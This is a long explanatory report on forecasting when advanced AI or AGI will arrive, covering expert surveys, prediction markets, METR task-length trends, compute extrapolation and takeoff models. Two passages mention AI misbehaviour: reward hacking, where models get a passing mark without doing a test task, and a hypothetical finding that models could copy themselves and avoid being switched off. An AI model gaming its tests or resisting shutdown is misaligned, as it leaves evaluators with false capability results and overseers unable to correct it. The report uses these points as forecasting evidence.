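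One XPT question was when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system that could pass four tests. It had to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, so their median alone conveys little of what they believed.

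After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI, defining it as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070, so they evidently thought a system could pass all four tests and still be a long way from AGI. Some of their other answers were inconsistent. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, even though the second period includes the first. About 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while 38% agreed that AGI would arise by 2072. These people had excellent records on questions that closed within months, and their answers support the doubts about how well that skill carries over to longer periods.

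The XPT forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. To keep its forecasts current, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 of the experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are at 7 and electricity at 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's average hardly changed.

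In the same spring round, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. The superforecasters gave the same two probabilities, but with 2047 in place of 2050.

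If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, though readers can easily take 2050 for that date. The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 only on a condition that they thought had an 80% chance of holding. Multiplying by 0.8 turns their conditional chances of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 into overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The 2057 estimate assumes that the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

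The institute itself has misreported a LEAP result. It announced in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected its wording after a reader pointed out that the experts had forecast what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

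### Metaculus and real-money markets

Metaculus doesn't select its forecasters, who earn points and a public record instead of money. They can revise their probabilities at any time, and the community forecast gives recent entries more weight. A change in opinion can therefore show up within days, whereas AI Impacts needs a new survey to detect one. But Metaculus forecasters are people who enjoy forecasting online, and many of them read the same news and blogs.

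In a real-money prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance can expect to make 20 cents by buying it, and her purchase pushes the price up. Once traders see no more profit in buying or selling, the price should be close to their combined estimate of the probability. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets fell in the 2030s.

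This reasoning works poorly for events that are years away, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. Suppose every informed trader gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2035, nine years from now, and savings earn 4% a year. A dollar paid in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹ today, or about 70 cents, so a contract with a 50% chance of paying a dollar is worth about 35 cents. The traders would buy "yes" only below 35 cents. They would also buy "no" only below 35 cents, which means when "yes" costs more than 65. Between 35 and 65 cents they have no reason to trade, so they would not correct a price set by a careless buyer.

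An exchange can remove most of this problem by paying interest on the money it holds. A trader can also sell before 2035 if news moves the price in her favour and somebody wants to buy. Many long-dated markets have few traders, though, so a quoted price is not very informative unless one also knows how much money it would take to move it.

The traders' other interests can also distort the price. An employee whose shares in an AI company will make her rich if AGI arrives needs extra money more in the world where it doesn't. Say a dollar is worth half as much to her in the AGI world, and she thinks the two worlds equally likely. The most she should pay for a "yes" contract is

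0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.33

or 33 cents, although she believes in a 50% chance. If many traders are in her position, the market will understate the probability without anyone being dishonest. Someone else might push the price up on purpose, for example to impress investors. In a busy market, other traders would profit by betting against him and correct the price. In a thin one, he might get away with it for the cost of a marketing campaign.

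People with a stake in AI expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Financial interest may explain some of this gap, but so may experience. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, against 26% of the other adults. Sarma and colleagues value the bets of investors with "skin in the game", but they also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. A strategist can follow both pieces of advice by treating insiders' views as evidence, since insiders have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and having someone without shares question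 them closely.

### Turning "AGI" into a question with an answer

Suppose a ministry wants forecasts on whether AGI will exist by 2030. As it stands, two reasonable people could look at the same AI system on 1 January 2031 and disagree about the answer. To prevent this, the question's author has to settle which work counts, what standard the system must reach, what it may cost, who must have access to it and who will check. One version would be:

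*By 31 December 2030, will a company sell access to an AI system that does at least 90 out of 100 office tasks as well as an experienced professional, for no more than the professional would cost? An independent institute will draw the tasks at random from work that people in 20 occupations did in 2025. Managers will mark the results without knowing who produced them. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the question is void.*

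Forecasters could now be scored on this question, but it covers much less than the ministry had in mind. It leaves out physical work, projects that take months, and systems that a company keeps to itself, which are the systems a unit testing for dangerous abilities would most want to know about. The ten failed tasks could also be the ones that make an employee worth having. Without the question's final sentence, an untested system would count as "no". A forecaster who saw a 60% chance of the ability and a 70% chance of someone paying for the test would then have to answer 42%, even if she cared only about the ability.

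Metaculus deals with the problem by listing tests. Its stricter AGI question resembles the XPT's, but it also requires a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. Such a list is easy to check, but a system counts as AGI only when it passes the hardest test. If a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by 2030 and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A system could run an accounting department and still not count because it can't assemble the model car. HLMI is broader than any such list because it covers every task, but nobody could test a machine on every task.

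A question can also leave AGI loosely defined and name a judge to decide whether it exists. XPT participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030 and about 75% by 2100. LEAP's AGI question depends on a majority vote of its panel. A judge can recognise an important system even if it fails a minor test, but forecasters must then also predict how the judge will decide. Bostrom might change his definition, and a panel's standards may rise as people get used to better machines.

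The most recent medians from each source show how much the targets differ.

| Who answered, and when | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus community, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | about 2033 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI that solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 |
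| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| XPT experts, October 2022 | A system that passes four tests | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | A system that passes four tests | 2060 |

When the XPT ended, Metaculus's median forecast was 2028 for its easier AGI question and 2040 for its stricter one. Its current date of about 2033 is 14 years earlier than the LEAP superforecasters' and 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts'. Part of the gap must arise because the LEAP question requires a system to beat most professionals in every office occupation. Differences between the participants may explain the rest, but testing this would require asking both groups both questions.

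Even the LEAP figures are more than six months old. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecast for an AI system that could replace a company's human AI researchers to 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. This change is a good reason to survey the LEAP panel again, but it doesn't indicate what the panel would forecast today, because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues have long expected faster progress than most forecasters.

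### Disagreement that outlasts debate

The organisers of the XPT hoped that months of argument would bring experts and superforecasters closer together. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, gives the final figures. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Hadshar adds that the two groups differed most on questions about AI. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%, though there were only nine of them.

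One explanation was that the participants had not tried hard enough. The institute therefore ran a second study with 22 people, chosen for their opposing views. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Each person spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. By the end, in Karger's judgment, they understood one another's arguments well, but their estimates had barely changed. He sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made a difference.

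If the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, events would soon show who was right. The institute looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. The best one it found would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. One candidate was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But they saw only a 1% chance of it happening, and if it did, they would still be at least 24 points below the worried group, whose estimate would also have risen.

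The disagreement is more about timing than it appears from these numbers. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They mostly disagree about how soon a disaster could follow the arrival of such systems, and about how well societies would cope in the meantime. Forecasting the arrival date of AGI more accurately would not settle either question.

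## Extrapolating trends in computing power, test scores and task length

A forecaster can measure something that has improved steadily and extend the trend, instead of asking people when they expect AI to reach a milestone. She still has to choose what to measure, which years to include and how far ahead to project, and with AI these choices can change the forecast date by years. Other technologies have longer records than AI, so they offer the best evidence on how quickly such projections go wrong.

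### What other technologies show

In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology changes by the same percentage every year:

p_t = p_0 e^(μt)

Here p_0 is the cost at the start, p_t is the cost t years later, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost falls. Wright's law relates cost to experience instead of time:

p = a x^(−b)

where x is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%.

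The two laws usually give similar forecasts, because production also tends to grow exponentially. If x grows at a rate g, so that x = x_0 e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

p = a x_0^(−b) e^(−bgt)

which is Moore's law with μ = −bg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better. When one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

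Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They pretended to stand at some past date, forecast later costs from the preceding years alone, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They treated y, the logarithm of the cost, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

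The last term is a random shock. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so a shock has a lasting effect. A forecaster who fits a straight line through the data instead assumes that the cost will return to the line, and will be too confident about distant years. Suppose she estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. Her expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of a yearly shock, is

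[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimate of μ, whose effect grows the further ahead she projects. The fraction in front accounts for the difficulty of estimating the size of the shocks from a few years of data. With m = 5, the squared error is 2.4 after one year and 60 after ten, so a typical error (the square root) grows fivefold, from 1.5 to 7.7 times the size of a typical yearly shock. With twenty years of data, the typical ten-year error would be only 4.1 times that size.

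In the real data, good years tended to follow good years, which makes errors larger than this formula implies. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for that, their method described the errors well. They used it to estimate, for example, that solar panels had only about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

This is a good record, but AI may be harder to forecast, because the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year with a typical shock of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale, while the cost of American milk fell by 2% a year with one of 0.02. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Their results apply to technologies with an established trend and don't show how often a promising technology stalls.

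### Computing power

The AI series most like theirs is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, that interval compounds into a much wider range, from about 1,000 times as much compute at fourfold growth to about 7,800 times at sixfold.

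Companies have achieved this growth by buying more and better chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Companies would reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped lengthening and everything else continued as before, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4) instead of fivefold. Over five years, it would increase about 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold.

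Chip supply may be another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much more slowly than training compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects they could hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

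The largest data centres take about two years to build, so a forecaster can see some of these changes coming by counting the ones under construction. The largest known data centre today has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects one that Meta is building to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. To forecast 2031, she has to rely almost entirely on the trend.

Even a perfect forecast of training compute would not show what the resulting AI systems could do. Some forecasters model the relationship between compute and abilities, but one can also extrapolate abilities directly.

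### Why forecasters convert scores to log-odds

Most measures of ability are benchmark scores, and a percentage score can't keep rising at a steady rate because it stops at 100. Forecasters therefore convert each score p, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p))

A model whose test score rises from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of tasks it can solve, though a newspaper might ignore the improvement. The rise is a gain of 0.71 in log-odds, close to the 0.81 gained in a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12% also adds two percentage points, but only 0.20 in log-odds.

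The conversion makes sense if a model's log-odds of solving a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty. On a test of equally difficult tasks, equal gains in ability then produce equal gains in log-odds. They produce few percentage points near 0% or 100% and many in the middle. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so this is only an approximation, but it changes forecasts a great deal. Suppose the best score on a test rose from 10% to 20% over the past year:

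| Years from now | Same gain in percentage points each year | Same gain in log-odds each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 60% | 87% |

Log-odds are least reliable at the extremes. On a test of 100 tasks, a model that scores 2% has solved two of them. The standard error of its log-odds is roughly 1/√(100 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 0.71, as large as the gain in log-odds from 2% to 4%. Near the top, if 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the trend flattens while ability continues to rise.

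Since any single test covers only a limited range of ability, Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. But an ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so a minister who hears that models will gain 14 points next year still won't know what they will be able to do.

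### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons use an easily understood unit, the time a person needs for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and computer security for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest tasks, such as identifying the shell script among four files, took people a few seconds. Longer ones included fixing an input error in a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).

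The researchers paid professionals, who averaged about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks, and recorded over 2,500 hours of work. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. For 21 tasks without usable timings, they estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

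For each model they fitted the curve

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The constant β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 25-hour task. Each fivefold increase in length divides its odds of success by four.

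Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. Horizons grew from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

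### Projecting to a month of work

In December 2025 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues had proposed a working month, 167 hours, as a significant threshold, partly because new employees need about that long to learn a job and become useful. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(167/5) = 5.1

At seven months per doubling, this takes 35 months and ends in November 2028. At four months per doubling, a pace recent models seemed to follow, it takes 20 months and ends in August 2027.

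The starting point is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the suite to 228 tasks, estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The ends of that interval are 2.1 doublings apart, so going from one to the other shifts the arrival date by eight months at the faster pace and 15 months at the slower one.

Later measurements support the faster projection. By November 2026, the horizon should have been about 15 hours at the slower pace and 34 hours at the faster one. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6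 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled three times in eleven months. Another 2.1 doublings at 3.6 months each would bring it to a working month in about July 2027, two years before the central estimate that Kwa and colleagues made from the full trend.

The comparison is rough because METR changed its tests in between. By May 2026 it was warning that its old suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes tasks with checkable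 answers much better than it describes research as a whole.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

Once models solve nearly every task in a suite, only a few hard tasks determine their horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the faster pace. Analysts' choices also matter more then. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

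Adding long tasks is expensive, since a professional may spend days on one attempt and then fail. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people's times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

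A constant proportional error doesn't affect the slope. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without becoming steeper. But the projected date still changes. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by almost five months at the faster pace. An error that grows with task length would also change the slope, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people.

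A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks were for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore double a model's horizon almost four times within that range. This might explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, already had a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.5 passed five hours nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

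Contamination can make progress look faster than it is. If test questions or their solutions end up in a model's training data, the model may remember answers it could not have worked out. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because people discuss them online. Kwa and colleagues checked for this with a small set of coding problems from METR's internal work, and models performed about as well as outside contractors' completion times would predict. But METR's regular staff, who knew the code, solved the same problems 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A one-hour horizon therefore corresponds to an hour's work for a newcomer, but perhaps only a few minutes' work for an experienced employee.

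Models also sometimes get a passing mark without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software to find suspicious runs, and then several people check them and correct the scores. An organisation that skipped this step could conclude that a model had become more capable at the tasks when it had only become better at cheating.

### Which years to count

METR's January revision gives three doubling times, depending on the year in which the trend begins. Starting from five hours in December 2025, they lead to very different dates for a working month:

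| First year of data | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | September 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | October 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | March 2027 |

In Farmer and Lafond's formula, a small m makes the error in the slope larger, so a forecaster might prefer the long record. But the formula assumes that the underlying rate stays constant. If companies changed how they train models in 2024, data from 2019 would make the forecast worse. Estimates of the recent pace can also change quickly. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, after testing more models and revising its tasks, METR put it at 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

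The pace may change again. It could slow if training compute reaches the limits on run length and chip supply, or speed up if AI systems do more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a roughly twofold speed-up. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a range of 1.3 to 3 and reports that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

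A slight bend in the trend matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Suppose the next doubling of task length takes four months. Five doublings would take 20 months at a constant pace, about 16 if each took 10% less time than the one before, and about 24 if each took 10% longer. Ten doublings, which would turn five hours of work into two and a half years, would take 40, about 26 and about 64 months in the same three cases. These cases are hard to tell apart using existing data. METR points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can imply completely different ceilings.

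### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, which many real jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", which included scarce resources and changing environments. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. If this holds for real work, messiness only delays when models can do it. For example, if real tasks required a horizon 32 times longer than METR's chart suggests, models would reach it after five more doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace.

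Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR-style horizons and horizons in actual use is large and growing. He derives METR-style horizons from the models' ECI scores and compares them with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If so, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend would still give dates that are too early.

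The size of the gap is less informative than it looks, because some real requests are impossible, for instance when a file is missing. Suppose 15% are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On a curve where the odds fall by a factor of four for each fivefold increase in task length, that alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Impossible requests explain slow growth less well, unless they became more common. Employees may also have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress, and a few months is a short period for judging a trend.

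Other evidence confirms that high scores don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A government unit that tests models for hacking skills cares about tasks such as breaking into a computer, where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again. METR's trend is fairly good evidence about such tasks, and a 50% success rate may be enough to cause harm. A labour ministry wants to know when employers will trust AI with whole jobs, which involve unclear instructions, other people and the risk of serious mistakes. It should give more weight to records of AI at work, although these cover too short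 a period to support a long projection.

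## Models that derive arrival dates from computing power and research effort

Some forecasters model the causes of AI progress so that they can estimate what would happen if companies ran short of chips, or if AI systems took over part of the research, which a trend line for task length can't show. They estimate how much computing power and research it would take to build a system with a given ability, then work out when companies will have supplied both. Sarma and colleagues say that two such models, Biological Anchors and Tom Davidson's takeoff model, have shaped expectations across research, industry and government. The AI Futures Project has since built a third, and its forecasters changed their predicted dates three times in 2026.

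### Biological Anchors

In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, estimated when a developer could first afford to train a transformative AI system. She compared the computing power needed to train one with the computing power a developer could buy.

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training would need. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 32. If an AI system could learn as efficiently as a child does, training it would take about 10²⁴ operations. If developers had to repeat the whole of evolution, she estimated that it would take about 10⁴¹. Her other four estimates fell between these extremes. One was based on the information in the human genome, and three were based on how the training needs of neural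 networks grow with their size and the length of their tasks. She gave the three network estimates together 65% of the weight, the genome 10%, evolution 10% and the human lifetime 5%. The remaining 10% covered the chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

How much training developers can afford depends on their budgets, the price of computing and the efficiency of their algorithms. Forecasters combine these into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles. The forecast arrival date is when developers can afford the effective compute needed to train the AI in question. Cotra's median arrival date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

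A simplified version of the model shows what drives the result. The largest training run of 2020 used about 3 × 10²³ operations. Suppose that training compute has since grown fivefold a year, as Epoch AI measured, and that better algorithms have tripled its effect each year, so that effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. The last column shows the dates if effective compute had grown only fourfold a year.

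| Operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Affordable at 15-fold growth | Affordable at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2021 | 2021 |
| 10³⁰ | 2026 | 2031 |
| 10³⁴ | 2029 | 2038 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2035 | 2050 |

The amount of computing power needed for transformative AI is the input that matters most and has the weakest evidence. Nobody knows whether brains are a good guide to what computers need. The lowest estimate, 10²⁴ operations, has been ruled out because developers passed it years ago without producing transformative AI. Faster growth makes the remaining uncertainty less important. At fourfold annual growth, moving from the lowest to the highest estimate delays the arrival date by almost three decades, and at 15-fold growth by about half that.

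### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI contributes nothing to research before the transformative system arrives. Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model starts with the effective compute needed for AI to do every cognitive task, for which his best guess was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. It also uses the ratio of that amount to the compute needed for AI to do a fifth of the tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess for the ratio was 10,000.

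The model then moves forward in small steps. In each step, effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Automating those tasks adds to the labour available for research on chips and algorithms, and investors spend more as AI becomes more valuable. Better chips, better algorithms and more money all raise effective compute for the next step. Tasks that AI can't yet do slow this process.

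This method also estimates the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Davidson's median was about three years. The length depends largely on the gap in effective compute between those two points. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 3.4 years, while crossing a 10-fold gap would take ten months. Feedback from AI research would shorten both times. For a government that plans to act once AI has visibly begun to replace workers, the length of the takeoff matters more than the date of AGI because it is the time left to act.

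### A feedback equation

How much the feedback shortens a takeoff depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the research effort, both set to 1 at the start. A simple equation is

growth rate of A = g × E × A^(−β)

where g is the starting growth rate and β measures diminishing returns. If β is 1, a company whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice the effort to keep improving it at the same rate. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. Suppose AI then takes over all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E equals A and

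growth rate of A = g × A^(1−β)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the total time is:

| Doublings of software efficiency | β = 0.8 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 7.5 months | 8.6 months |
| 5 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 81 months |
| 20 | 29 months | 34 years |

After two doublings the cases are only a month apart, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Yet one leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, and the other to a long slowdown. With β at 0.8, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 31 months. That is physically impossible, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the process first.

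Experiments are one thing it leaves out. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and more researchers don't create more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the chips fixed, E becomes A^0.55 instead of A, and the exponent in the growth equation falls from 1 − β to 0.55 − β. At a β of 0.8, each doubling now takes 19% longer than the last, whereas before it took 13% less time. Growth therefore no longer explodes, even though returns to research are the same.

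Progress might accelerate again if better software made AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous. If doubling A tripled the useful labour, E would be A^0.87, and progress would accelerate, though slowly. The outcome therefore depends on how much labour better AI supplies, how far that labour can make up for scarce chips, and how fast ideas get harder to find, all of which are uncertain.

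### The *AI 2027* scenario and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Five research appendices and computer simulations support the story.

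The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about the forecast. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, and other team members had later medians. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event 80% likely to come after 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

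In December 2025 the team replaced the simulations with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts a series of milestones:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would prefer, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
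- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

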